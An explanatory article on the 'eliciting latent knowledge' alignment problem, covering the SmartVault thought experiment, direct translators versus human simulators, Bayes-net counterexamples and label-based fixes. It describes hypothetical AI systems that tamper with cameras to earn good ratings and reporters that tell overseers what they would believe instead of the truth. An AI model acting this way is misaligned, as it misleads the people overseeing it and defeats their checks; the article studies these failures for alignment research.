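# Eliciting latent knowledge: getting a model to report what it believes rather than what a human would say

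## A model that predicts more than its supervisors can see

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend. A machine-learning model can learn things about the world that its supervisors do not know and cannot check. The problem is how to train the model, or a second component that reads its internal state, to answer questions using what the model has learned rather than with whatever its supervisors would find believable. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, posed the problem in Christiano, Cotra and Xu's report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (December 2021).

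"Latent" knowledge is information that a model has and uses but does not state. The abstract of a talk by Christiano, which Gerlach posted as *Eliciting latent knowledge*, gives the example of a video model that infers the positions and velocities of objects because they help it predict the next frame, though it outputs only pixels. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a hypothetical society that invented machine learning before Newtonian mechanics. It trains a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and the network then accurately forecasts the positions many days ahead. Something inside the network does the job that the laws of motion do for an astronomer, but the network outputs only a list of positions.

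Training can put information into a model without anyone choosing to put it there. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It turns an input into an output by computing layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. The loss is a score for how bad the output is. For a video model, it is roughly how far the forecast lies from what the camera later recorded. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this over many examples. Programmers choose the data and the loss, but not what the activations represent. Training also constrains the network only on the training examples. Many parameter settings fit those examples, and the network's behaviour on inputs unlike them (its generalization) depends on which setting gradient descent reached.

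### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. Its many sensors and actuators can work together to stop even sophisticated robbers. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery, so an AI system operates it.

1. A trained model, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions.
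2. People look at forecasts and rate how good the outcome looks. Another model learns to predict their ratings, so that nobody has to watch every forecast.
3. A search procedure goes through a large number of action sequences, and the vault executes the one whose forecast rates best.

Most of the action sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow. That seems tolerable, because people can still judge the result.

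Suppose the search is comparing two plans. One drops a gate in front of the robber, who has a one in ten chance of getting past it, so a tenth of the forecast futures end with an empty pedestal and the plan rates about 0.9. The other lets the robber take the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. In every forecast future, the camera then shows a diamond on a pedestal, so this plan rates close to 1 and the search picks it. No part of the system needs a motive to deceive for this to happen. The search maximizes the rating of a picture, and controlling the picture is an effective way to do that. Better predictors and wider searches make the problem worse because they find more such plans and forecast their results more reliably.

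Scott Alexander's essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes a version of the diamond vault example in which the thief tapes the photo of the diamond to the camera himself. In this version, the vault's AI learns from reward instead of searching over forecasts, and it gradually learns to help thieves tape up the photo because those runs also get good ratings.

Under most plans in which a robber reaches the pedestal, later footage shows it empty. Under this plan, the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show the photograph of the diamond, so something in its activations must distinguish this robbery from an ordinary one. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor could not have forecast this footage without some grasp of the tampering, which is what they mean when they say it "knows".

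The argument is stronger for the camera than for the diamond. A covered lens changes every later frame, so a predictor must represent the covering to predict the footage well. After that, the diamond's location may never affect what the camera records. A predictor that does well across many plans would probably still track the diamond, since under some plans the photograph covering the lens falls off, but that is a guess about what training produces. The argument also doesn't imply that the information is in one place or in a form that resembles any human concept.

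If the evaluators could get the predictor's own answer to whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, a "no" would be enough to reject the plan. They would not need to understand how the tampering worked or what the AI is trying to do. The search would also no longer favour tampering, because the photograph plan would now rate badly.

Christiano and colleagues add a second "head" to the predictor so that people can ask it questions. A head is an output stage, and one network can have several that share the same earlier computation. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares this to a chess network in which training rewards one head when black wins and another when white wins, and both use the same chess skill. In the vault example, one head produces video, while the other, the reporter, takes a question and the predictor's activations and produces an answer.

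An appendix to the ARC report makes this concrete with a particular architecture, a variational autoencoder. Let $z$ be a list of numbers that describes what is going on in the vault. One part of the network guesses $z$ from the earlier footage and the actions. Another part infers $z$ with hindsight, after seeing the later footage as well. A third turns $z$ into video. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}} - \log p_\theta(\text{after} \mid z),$$

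where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, "after" is the later footage, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the guess about $z$ lies from the hindsight version. So the network does well when it foresees what it will later conclude, and when its description of events accounts for the video. The reporter is then a function of a question and $z$. People grade its answers after watching the footage, which they can only do reliably when the footage reveals what happened. A reporter that passes might be converting the predictor's picture of the world into human terms (a direct translator), or it might be giving the answer that a person who saw the video would give (a human simulator).

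### What a solution has to do

The formal statement starts from what Christiano and colleagues call the unaligned benchmark: an architecture $M_\theta$, a loss $\mathcal{L}$, and an optimization algorithm that finds parameters $\theta^*$ with a low loss. This is the system a developer would build with no thought for honesty. A solution to ELK supplies a modified architecture, which can also answer a natural-language question $Q$ after it has produced its other outputs, and a modified training procedure that uses a similar amount of computation. The trained result must

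- run in similar time to the benchmark;
- achieve a similar loss when nobody asks it anything;
- never give an answer $A$ that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than some other answer $A'$.

Without the clauses about cost, the problem would be much easier, and a solution would matter less. One could run a weaker vault whose plans people understand, or spend decades studying the predictor before switching it on. But developers have a reason to skip honesty if they can get the same performance without it for a fraction of the price, and the authors want to remove that reason.

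The clause about answers requires only that the model be honest, meaning that its answer matches what it has worked out. An honest model can still be mistaken, so if the robber fools the predictor too, "the diamond is there" is an acceptable answer.

The problem then depends on what "knows" means, and Christiano and colleagues admit they have no formal definition. They think they can do without one for now because, in the failures that interest them, it is obvious whether the model knows. They instead list signs for judging a proposed counterexample, which is a possible world where a training method produces a reporter that hides something. Suppose the model answers $A$ and a critic claims it knew that $A'$ was better. The claim is convincing if all of the following hold.

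- The question is plainly about something in the outside world, call it $Z$, both in this case and in the relevant training examples.
- $A$ and $A'$ are very different answers. If they are estimates of a quantity, they differ by much more than the uncertainty about it.
- $Z$ has observable effects, and people roughly understand them.
- The model understands how people talk about $Z$. It can predict what they would say about it, hypothetical cases included, and it answers correctly where people can determine $Z$ for themselves, if correct answers lower its loss.
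- $Z$ matters to the original task, so that the best output would have been different if $Z$ had been different.
- Some feature of the model's computation reliably goes along with $Z$, and the model achieves a lower loss because it does.
- On this particular input, that same feature earns the model a much lower loss in the actual world, where $A'$ is right, than it would have had in a world where $A$ was the better answer.

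A network can encode a fact by accident and never use it, and the signs about loss exclude that case. They also settle the worry about the missing diamond. If its whereabouts made no difference to any footage the predictor had to forecast, then a wrong answer about it may be plain ignorance. The authors do not claim that knowledge requires every item on the list, and they leave room for a case that meets them all and still does not look like knowledge. They also have no general test for whether an arbitrary network satisfies the list; human judgment is the final arbiter. (Philosophers' standards for belief are a separate and stricter matter.)

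### Plain questions only

Christiano and colleagues restrict themselves to "narrow" elicitation, which covers only questions that already mean something to the person asking and that have a clear right answer for anyone who understood what was happening. They do not count it against a method if it fails on borderline cases or does not teach people new concepts. In one of their examples, an AI explains influenza by viruses while its overseers believe in miasma. They would not accept a muddled answer about miasma as a counterexample, because the overseers' concept is too poor to support a definite answer.

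They do want the reporter to distinguish the ordinary explanation of a scene from others that would produce the same forecast. Suppose the forecast shows people living normal lives. The ordinary explanation is that these people are alive and well and that a working camera filmed them. But the data might not come from the camera, or the camera might be facing a moving picture. The figures could also be automata, actors trained to look happy, or the original people with tiny computers now controlling some of their neurons. The reporter doesn't need to explain how any of these alternatives works. Even "it happened by chance" would be acceptable, as long as the reporter does not endorse the ordinary explanation when it is false.

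"Eliciting latent knowledge" uses two examples to distinguish an acceptable explanation from a wrong one. In the first, Alice asks Bob for a random number, and he says seven because microscopic machines in his brain tipped a neuron. "Randomness" is a fine explanation because Alice never had a better one in mind. In the second, she asks him for the capital of France, and he says Paris. If a device has replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts, it is wrong to say that he answered from what he learned at school.

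"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests that narrow answers may be enough for safety, though with less confidence than its other claims. An AI that keeps people safe and leaves them room to grow wiser can let them postpone the hard questions about what they want. By the time it is unclear whether people are alive or healthy, something has already gone wrong. The paper sketches a scheme in which a person uses narrow answers to choose which near-future version of themselves to trust. That version chooses a successor, and so on, until a much wiser delegate judges the AI's plans.

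Narrow questions can miss subtle manipulation. For example, a ten-second advertisement, chosen with superhuman care, could lead a viewer to devote their life to paperclips five years later, without anything happening along the way that a narrow question would catch. "Eliciting latent knowledge" suggests comparing this viewer with the versions of them who happened to see other advertisements. Almost none of those versions would be interested in paperclips, which makes the one who is suspect. The paper describes the idea as far from worked out, and it requires the AI to answer counterfactual questions that it may be unable to answer.

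### Would more cameras do?

The natural response to a covered camera lens is to add more oversight, which could include a second camera, many cameras that film each other, raters who pay closer attention, or a guard who walks into the vault and writes a report. Christiano and colleagues favour all of these measures but do not want to depend on them.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" first argues that adding sensors may stop working once plans become sophisticated enough. If it does keep working, that is luck in which systems people happened to build, and the paper seeks training methods that hold up in the worst case. The predictor has to forecast each new sensor's readings and the raters have to judge them, so the search looks for plans that seem fine on every sensor at once. The same applies to a guard who reports on the vault, and in the worst case the vault incapacitates the guard and writes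 the report itself.

They also reply that an owner who keeps buying sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is in a dangerous and unstable position. The search is looking for ways to fool the owner, while the predictor contains unused information that would settle whether the diamond is safe.

The force of the worst-case argument depends on how close the worst case is. If fooling ten independent sensors is harder than stopping the robber, the search will find a plan that stops the robber, and that could remain true for a long time with systems of limited ability. The objection that this is unstable still holds, because the owner can't tell when fooling the sensors has become easier. People could also refuse to build systems that choose incomprehensible plans by their predicted results, but "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" raises the concern that such systems may work so well that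 somebody builds them anyway.

### Where the problem came from

The earliest write-up of this problem known to ARC is *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). An agent's goal refers to things in its model of the world, and if the agent replaces the model, the goal may no longer refer to anything. De Blanc's example is an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the motion of atoms. The agent then switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects. Defining goals over sensory inputs would avoid the problem, since the inputs stay the same whatever the model. De Blanc rejected this because a sensory signal is only a proxy for changes outside the agent, and the agent may manipulate the signal, as in the example from ten years later of a photograph placed over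 a camera lens.

He proposed a map $\phi$ from states of the new model to states of the old one, which turns an old goal $U$ into $U \circ \phi$. He chose $\phi$, along with a map in the other direction, so that each model could simulate the other and both would predict similar sensor readings. In his test, an agent's goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor with four positions, and it then learns that there are five. The best of ten runs matched the old right end with the new one, so the goal carried over correctly. He called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. Christiano and colleagues believe it fails on the same sort of counterexample as their own proposals.

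Yudkowsky (2015) had earlier used diamond as an example in *Diamond maximizer*, which asked how to specify an agent that makes as much diamond as possible given vast computing power. He picked diamond because it has a crisp physical definition. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains why that definition does not help much. There is no general rule for finding the carbon atoms in an arbitrary program that predicts a webcam well, even if the program contains a perfect atomic model of the world. An agent that instead values pictures of diamonds will build something that seizes the webcam and displays them.

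In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth applied the question to human values. People care whether strangers they will never meet are really happy, which they can't observe and which can differ from their own estimate. Wentworth asked what in the world, or in an AI's model of it, corresponds to the hidden variables that people care about. Christiano and colleagues regard this as essentially the same problem as theirs. They credit researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with working on it long before they did, and see their own contribution as a narrower and more concrete version for models trained by gradient descent.

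Christiano had been approaching the problem from machine learning. *Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) imagines a model that predicts very well what a woman named Alice will say, perhaps by representing her thoughts in detail, yet cannot directly answer "What is Alice thinking?" In 2021, *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* described the obvious remedy, which is to train an AI both on a task and on questions that people can answer reliably, and hope that it learns to tell everything it knows. An AI that buys a stock because it expects a merger should then mention the merger. After seven years of conversations with machine-learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that many of the optimists were counting on this kind of generalization. That was partly why he wanted to look for cases where it fails, and *answering questions honestly given world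 model mismatches* took up the case where the AI's model of the world differs from ours.

*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, called ELK "central to alignment" because most plans for controlling a powerful AI reward it for results that look good. The SmartVault shows that results can look good without being good. Christiano and colleagues think that if an AI answered plain questions honestly, one could construct a reward that people would be happy to see it maximize. They expect the same techniques to help with a system that behaves well in training only because it is in training, since there too the task is to favour an honest solution over another with the same loss.

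They also observe that nobody they talked to was willing to accept leaving the problem unsolved, which could mean, for example, that AIs build a complicated factory in Tanzania and no human can find out whether it makes weapons. The optimists expected either that honesty would be easy to train or that weaker AIs, whose work people can still check piece by piece, would solve the problem before it became pressing. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25% chance that the following year would bring enough progress to change the outlook.

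## Why correct human labels fit two different reporters (December 2021)

Christiano and colleagues begin with the remedy that Christiano described earlier in 2021. In the vault example, this baseline method is to train the reporter only on scenes that people can judge with confidence and hope that it stays honest on the rest.

Such scenes come from letting a weak AI operate the vault. Its action sequences are simple enough that a person can follow them and, with the footage, work out everything that happened. The weak AI sometimes interferes with the camera, but so clumsily that every rater notices. The training data therefore includes correctly labeled sensor tampering, but none that a person would miss.

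Many reporters would fit such data. One could answer correctly in every year except 2022, when it would reply "banana" to every question, and data from 2021 would not rule it out. Christiano and colleagues ignore such reporters because they expect ordinary regularization to eliminate them. Regularization adds a penalty to training that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, and the banana rule is extra machinery that never improves a score. They were looking for a wrong reporter with no such useless part, one that gradient descent might find as readily as the right one.

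### Two Bayes nets

To describe that reporter, they need to specify how the predictor and the people who label the scenes reason, so they suppose that both use Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of which facts depend on which. Each node stands for something that can take different values, such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal, and arrows lead to it from the nodes it directly depends on. For every combination of values of those nodes, the net gives the probability of each value of the node they point to. Together, these probabilities determine the probability of every combination of values for all the nodes.

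A net is easy to run forwards, by picking values for the nodes at the top, then for the nodes below them, and so on. Reasoning backwards from evidence is harder, because the evidence could have come about in many ways. With a small net, one can list every combination of node values, cross out those that contradict the evidence, and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. This takes far too long with a large net, so a realistic system would use an approximation.

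Here is a tiny net with invented numbers. A robber takes the diamond one time in ten, and in one theft out of a thousand he leaves a photograph of it over the lens. The camera shows a diamond if either the diamond or the photograph is in front of it. Someone watches the footage and sees a diamond. Only two possibilities remain. Either the diamond is there, which had a probability of 0.9, or it has gone and the camera is filming a photograph, which had a probability of 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. The probability that the diamond is there is now

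$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.0001} \approx 0.9999.$$

A viewer who reasons correctly with this net will be 99.99% sure the diamond is there even while looking at the photograph.

In the test case, the predictor's net has nodes for the first part of the video, the actions, and the second part of the video. It also has a huge number of other nodes, which may represent coarse facts, such as whether the diamond is in the room, or fine details, such as the voltage on a particular wire. To make a forecast, the predictor fixes the first part of the video and the actions, computes the probabilities of everything else, and outputs only those for the second part of the video. Any information it has about a covered lens is in the probabilities it doesn't output.

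The people who label the scenes have a different net, with nodes for the things people talk about. They see both parts of the video and the actions, infer what probably happened, and answer from the nodes the question is about.

### Two ways to compute an answer

Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to be a direct translator, which works out the value of each human node from the predictor's nodes. For example, people might have a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a node for every point in space, which records what is there. The translator goes through the points until it finds the diamond, checks which of the human options covers that spot, and sets the human node to that option. It then answers the question from the human nodes, as a person would. If the diamond is in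 the robber's pack, the translator reports that, whatever the camera shows.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" warns about a reporter called the human simulator. It takes only the first part of the video, the actions, and the predicted second part from the predictor. It enters these into a copy of the human net and infers what a person would conclude. In the tiny net above, the simulator reports that the diamond is almost certainly there, while the translator reports that it is gone, because the predictor forecast the photograph.

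Christiano had written out an earlier version of this contrast in *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. Let $s$ be a history of the world in human terms, $P$ the probabilities that people assign to such histories, and $O(s)$ the footage that a history would produce. The same letters with a prime stand for the AI's versions. Someone asks a question $q$ about footage $\omega$. Then

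$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q,\omega) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\; P(s \mid O(s)=\omega)\big),$$

$$\text{IntendedAnswer}(q,\omega) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\; c(P'(s' \mid O'(s')=\omega))\big).$$

Both reporters use the function Answer to turn beliefs in human terms into a sentence, but they get those beliefs in different ways. The intended reporter infers a history in the AI's terms and converts it to human terms with the map $c$. The other reporter reasons from the footage using only the human model. This amounts to an indirect map from the AI's histories to human ones, which takes the AI's history, works out what footage it would produce, and then works out what a person would infer from that footage.

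Christiano's example is a camera that shows a cat. In one AI history there is a real cat in the room, and in another someone has hacked the camera to show one. The map $c$ sends the real cat to "real cat" and the fake to "fake cat". The roundabout map sends both to "real cat", since the footage is the same. People have the concept of a hacked camera, so they could express the right answer, but they wouldn't arrive at it from this footage.

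Even the intended map loses information. If the AI's model includes bacteria and the human one doesn't, then after translation Alice is just "sick", and sickness strikes unpredictably. Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem. He came to think, without much confidence, that it is probably tolerable, because events people can't understand matter to them only through consequences they can understand. There is also no general recipe for $c$. Christiano and colleagues' intuition is that both nets predict well because each corresponds to reality in some way, and that the translator should go from the predictor's net to reality, then to the human net. They can't make this precise, but for a counterexample they only need a case where the right translation is obvious, such as the diamond's location.

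### An example with invented numbers

Suppose people have labelled 1,000 simple scenes according to whether the diamond is still on the pedestal at the end. In one version, every label is correct. In another, sunlight on a glass case hides the diamond in ten scenes, so the pedestal looks empty and every rater marks the diamond as gone.

After training, the vault evaluates 100 more sophisticated plans, and the reporter answers the same question about the forecast for each. Twenty of the plans let a robber take the diamond and cover the lens with a perfect photograph. The other 80 are meant to stop him. The best of these keeps the diamond in 95% of its forecast futures, and in the other 5% the camera plainly shows an empty pedestal.

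| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that match the labels, all labels correct | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Answers that match the labels, ten mistakes from glare | 990 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Hidden thefts reported | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Rating of the best plan that tries to stop the robber | 0.95 | about 0.95 |
| Rating of each hidden theft | close to 0 | close to 1 |

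An owner who picked a plan at random would pick a hidden theft one time in five. But the search picks the plan with the highest rating, and with the human simulator the 20 hidden thefts are rated above every other plan, so the owner loses the diamond every time. Making such plans rarer would hardly help, because the search would pick even a single hidden theft among a million plans if it found it. With the direct translator, the search picks the plan that works 95% of the time, which is much better for the owner even though its rating is lower than the one the human simulator gives the thefts.

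The table shows two separate failures. When all the labels are correct, the two reporters tie, and something other than the data determines which one training produces. Alexander's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares this choice to a coin flip, because "tell the truth" and "say what the questioner thinks is true" both fit the list of right answers. When ten labels are wrong, the data favours the simulator. As Alexander explains, even one wrong label means that only the second rule still fits the list.

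The mistakes in the example did no harm, since the raters erred on the side of caution and no diamond was lost. These mistakes still count against the translator because they can be predicted from the footage, so a model of the raters can reproduce them. If a rater sometimes presses the wrong key at random, neither reporter can predict it, and on average it penalizes both equally.

### Why more labels of the same kind do not help

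With a million correct labels instead of a thousand, both reporters still match every label. If glare makes one label in a hundred wrong, as before, the translator matches 10,000 fewer labels than the simulator, up from 10. The labels record what people conclude from the footage and the actions, and the simulator computes exactly that, so it agrees with every new label made the same way.

Yudkowsky had traced this problem to how labels are produced. In *Look where I’m pointing, not at my finger*, a trainer wants an AI to pick out a strawberry on a pedestal. A farm grows the strawberry, and one person carries it to the pedestal. A second person sees it, classifies it as a strawberry and presses a button. The resulting labels depend on the second person's judgment and button press as much as on the strawberry.

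More varied labels remove other wrong rules. Alexander imagines training a language model on questions about broken mirrors and stepping on cracks, where the right answer is that nothing happens and anyone who says otherwise is superstitious. The model might learn to give that answer to everything, including a question about sticking a fork in an electrical socket. Adding the fork question and its correct answer to the training data fixes this. This doesn't work on the human simulator, because someone would have to find a scene where the correct label differs from what a person would conclude, and then label it correctly. A person who has only the footage and the actions can't do that.

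Testing the reporter on fresh scenes doesn't help either if the developer gets the answers in the same way. If the developer sets aside 200 of the correctly labelled scenes, both reporters will get all 200 right. In *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano extended the point to the choice of loss. Under any loss, a policy can aim for a good score rather than an honest answer, and it will then go wrong wherever people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) later turned this kind of argument into a theorem.

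### When some of the labels are wrong

Yudkowsky put more weight on mistaken labels. Christiano and colleagues read him as fairly hopeful about handling them in the machine learning of the time, but not in a sufficiently powerful AI, because its best model of the labels would always include the person who pressed the button. They set the problem aside for most of their argument and returned to it in an appendix.

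*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* starts with the training method, mainly because even perfect data wouldn't be enough. The method has to favor the translator when both reporters fit the labels equally well. Any method that does this would also tolerate a few label errors, because the slightly better fit they give the other reporter wouldn't outweigh that bias. Until someone finds such a method, nobody can tell how many errors it would tolerate or what kind of data it would need.

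"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives rough figures for how rare labeling errors must be. If 10,000 scenes are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would probably leave no errors in the training set. A reporter that needs a billion scenes would require a rate of about one in a billion. The report suggests that people could reach such rates with enough care, at least for some questions. That is optimistic, and the cases it treats as most worrying may be those where an honest reporter is complicated and needs a lot of training data. Methods that let a reporter learn from less data would help, but some might also make the simulator easier to learn.

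The appendix also suggests ways to reduce the damage, and the glare example shows what each would do.

- **A more forgiving loss.** Training compares the reporter's answer with an alternative and penalizes it only if a person is confident that the alternative is better. This removes the penalty for harmless differences in wording and for cases where the rater has doubts. In the glare scenes the raters have no doubts, so the translator still loses ten points.
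- **An AI critic.** A second model points out how the rater might be wrong, for instance that the sun is reflecting off the case. The rater can then decline to judge the scene. An AI that can predict both the truth and what people will think should be good at finding such warnings. But a very capable critic might be able to make a person doubt anything, so the authors would rely on techniques such as debate, in which AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge.
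- **A search for influential examples.** Developers collect some scenes on which the two reporters disagree and calculate which training examples pushed the reporter towards the simulator's answers. The ten glare scenes should stand out, and people can throw them away or label them again more carefully.

All of this is plausible if the training method already favours the translator. Otherwise, removing the ten errors just leaves the two reporters tied at 1,000 again. In 2023, researchers began to test how strongly real models respond to wrong labels.

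### Could translation be the easiest thing to learn?

Although both reporters fit the training data equally well, gradient descent might have a strong tendency to find one of them, and there is a decent argument that it would be the translator. The predictor has already inferred what happened, so the translator only has to look up the result and put it into human terms. The simulator ignores that result and runs a second inference in a different net to recover what a person would have thought. Christiano and colleagues found this hope plausible at first sight.

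The argument succeeds only if the translation is easier to learn than the human model. The translator must contain the map $c$, while the simulator must contain the human net and some way to reason with it. If the predictor has a node for the diamond's location, that part of $c$ may be tiny. If it represents atoms, or patterns that match no human concept, $c$ may be very large. The human net is the same size in both cases. So showing that translation is easy for one predictor would be good evidence about predictors with similar concepts, but weaker evidence about a far more capable one.

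The predictor may already contain a model of humans that the reporter can use. People appear in the scenes it forecasts, so it has to predict what they do, and the reporter might reuse that model to predict what they would answer. Christiano gave this as one of two reasons why the naive strategy might fail, along with predictable errors in the labels. By December, he and his co-authors considered the reuse a side issue, because preventing it would not stop a reporter from learning its own model of people, which could still be easier than learning to translate.

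These arguments don't prove that the simulator is easier to learn. In his post on mismatched world models, Christiano admitted that his argument for the simulator's simplicity didn't feel solid, and he thought someone should check it against specific examples. Perhaps learning $c$ also makes it easier to learn how people see the world, which would offset part of the difficulty of learning $c$. But an optimist who wants to rely on the baseline method needs a reason to expect that, for predictors that know much more than we do, the translator is easier to learn by enough to outweigh the mistakes people will make in the labels.

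Many alignment researchers doubted that this kind of training could ever work. Christiano disagreed with them mostly about method. He wanted to find the simplest hard case before concluding that the problem was hard, and the two Bayes nets were an attempt to describe such a case.

### Is the test case too simple?

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a real neural network isn't one tidy Bayes net. They expect a trained predictor to exploit shortcuts and correlations, use different models in different situations, and perhaps do some learning while it runs.

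"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" defends the simplification by appealing to its worst-case goal, which it pursues through a game. A "builder" proposes a method, and a "breaker" tries to describe a possible world, however unlikely, in which the method fails. A predictor that reasons with a Bayes net is possible, and an honest reporter for it exists, namely the direct translator, so a method that can't be trusted to find that reporter fails the test. The report adds that it is hard to see why a method would work on a messy predictor but fail on a tidy one.

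This is a good answer for anyone who shares the goal, but it is much less informative for someone who wants to know whether the next large model will have this problem, since a possible world may be very improbable. The authors add that a realistic predictor would probably use something like inference in a Bayes net at least some of the time, and that they found similar counterexamples in the other simple test cases they tried. They also guess that messiness, if it makes any difference, makes honesty harder to train. But they allow that it could delay the problem. In what they call a caricature, a method that works for Bayes nets of up to a billion parameters might keep working for a messy network until it reaches a trillion, because most of the messy network's parameters don't describe a single unified model.

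If people label scenes by looking at footage and actions, then a reporter that computes what people conclude from footage and actions will fit the labels, whatever happens inside the predictor. This half of the argument doesn't need Bayes nets. The other half uses them to show that an honest alternative exists and to compare how much computation each reporter needs.

Christiano and colleagues also worked the example out in Conway's Game of Life, to show that it doesn't depend on vague talk about diamonds. The game is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes step by step under three fixed rules. The predictor uses these rules to assign a probability to every possible history of the grid. The people in this world see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they explain the changing totals with a short list of objects, one of which has size five and drifts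 diagonally. Someone asks how likely this object is to be at a certain place at a certain time. The direct translator identifies the arrangement of cells that makes up the object and adds up the probabilities of all the histories with that arrangement at that place and time. The human simulator reduces each history to its totals, works out which objects a person would infer from them, and averages the results. If something else on the grid produces the same totals, the simulator still reports the object.

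## Attempts to fix the problem with better labels (December 2021)

If people label scenes using only the footage and the actions, more labels will not distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. The natural next step is to get labels from someone who knows more than the footage shows. Christiano and colleagues considered three ways of doing this and concluded that none is enough in the worst case.

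### The builder and the breaker

They test ideas with a game that has two roles, a builder and a breaker. A round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes a training method.
2. The breaker describes a world in which the method might fail, including how the predictor works inside and how people reason.
3. The builder says which reporter they hope training will find in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might find instead.
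5. The builder can attack the breaker's story by asking for more detail, until it contradicts itself or it becomes clear that training would find the good reporter after all.

If the breaker's story holds up, the builder needs a new method; otherwise the breaker has to find another story. The baseline failed in one such round, where the breaker's world contained two Bayes nets and the bad reporter was the human simulator.

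To win, the breaker has to show that the reporter gave a plainly wrong answer even though the model understood the question and knew the answer was wrong, judged by the signs of knowledge in the problem statement. The answer "the diamond is there" is plainly wrong if a robber has stolen the diamond and left a fake, but not if the diamond's atoms have been replaced with other carbon atoms over many years.

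The breaker does not have to show that the world is likely. *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) describes the same approach. In the comments, Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decides that a failure story is good enough to give up on an algorithm. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. The stories can also stay vague, as long as the breaker could fill in any detail on request.

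The objection to this approach is that it rejects methods that would work. A method could produce honest reporters for every system built in the next decade and still lose the game because it fails on one strange predictor that nobody ever trains.

Christiano and colleagues reply that they fear methods that work up to about human level and fail soon afterwards. A method that depends on AI systems not being able to outsmart people could fail quickly once they can, with little warning or time to find a replacement. They also think the worst case may be easier to study. A researcher can check many methods on paper in the time it takes to implement one, and can use very simple examples, because a worst-case method has to handle those too.

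This is a good reason to look for a worst-case method but a weaker reason to discard the others, and the authors don't really discard them. If they had a powerful AI and little time to prepare, they would collect labels from different people who make different mistakes, add a small amount of extremely careful data, and use as much AI assistance as they could. Christiano also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights are coming, so that only empirical work matters.

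### Labels from the person who ran the vault

A trusted person could operate the vault by hand, try to fool other people who are watching, and then label the scene. This would give correct labels for some thefts that no observer would notice, which the baseline could not provide.

Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An observer who studies the footage and the actions thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, sees that the plan uses none of these, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer, and training now penalizes it. The direct translator does better because the predictor had to work out what the plan would do to the camera.

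The breaker answers with a reporter that simulates a much more thorough observer. This observer still reasons only with human concepts, but it checks all hundred vulnerabilities and finds number 9. Perfect inference of this kind is impossible in general. For example, if the operator encrypts a message, even an identical person could take exponentially long to recover it. So the breaker assumes only that the reporter does the best inference it can.

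As an invented example, suppose operators stage 100 thefts and the predictor fails to detect ten of them. A simulated ordinary observer might catch 20. The direct translator catches 90, since it can report only what the predictor detected. The thorough reporter again matches it, because humans devised every theft, and a good enough search through human ideas can therefore identify any trick that the predictor could.

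The direct translator and the thorough reporter give different answers when the vault's AI finds an attack that relies on something humans don't know. In the report's example, the AI uses an unknown fact about transistors to corrupt the computer's memory through a sequence of actions that looks innocuous. The direct translator reports the tampering. The thorough reporter searches every human idea, finds nothing, and says that the diamond is safe. Imitating a human operator who knows what the plan was for would not fix this, because a human could only have hit on the attack by accident and would have been as surprised as anyone watching.

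### AI assistants that extend human understanding

If the problem is that people lack some concept, they could learn it. People already extend their understanding of the world by reading, arguing and running experiments, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science". AI assistants could make this much faster.

An assistant that explains things might mislead people. Several proposals try to prevent this, including debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling. Loosely, they train AI only on tasks that can be split into smaller tasks, and so on until a person can check the smallest pieces directly. Nobody knows whether this works well enough, but the authors assume it does, because they think labelling fails even then.

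Assistants of this kind would fix the transistor case by explaining the effect to the operator, who could then stage attacks that use it and label them correctly. A reporter limited to the old human concepts would get those scenes wrong and score worse than the translator.

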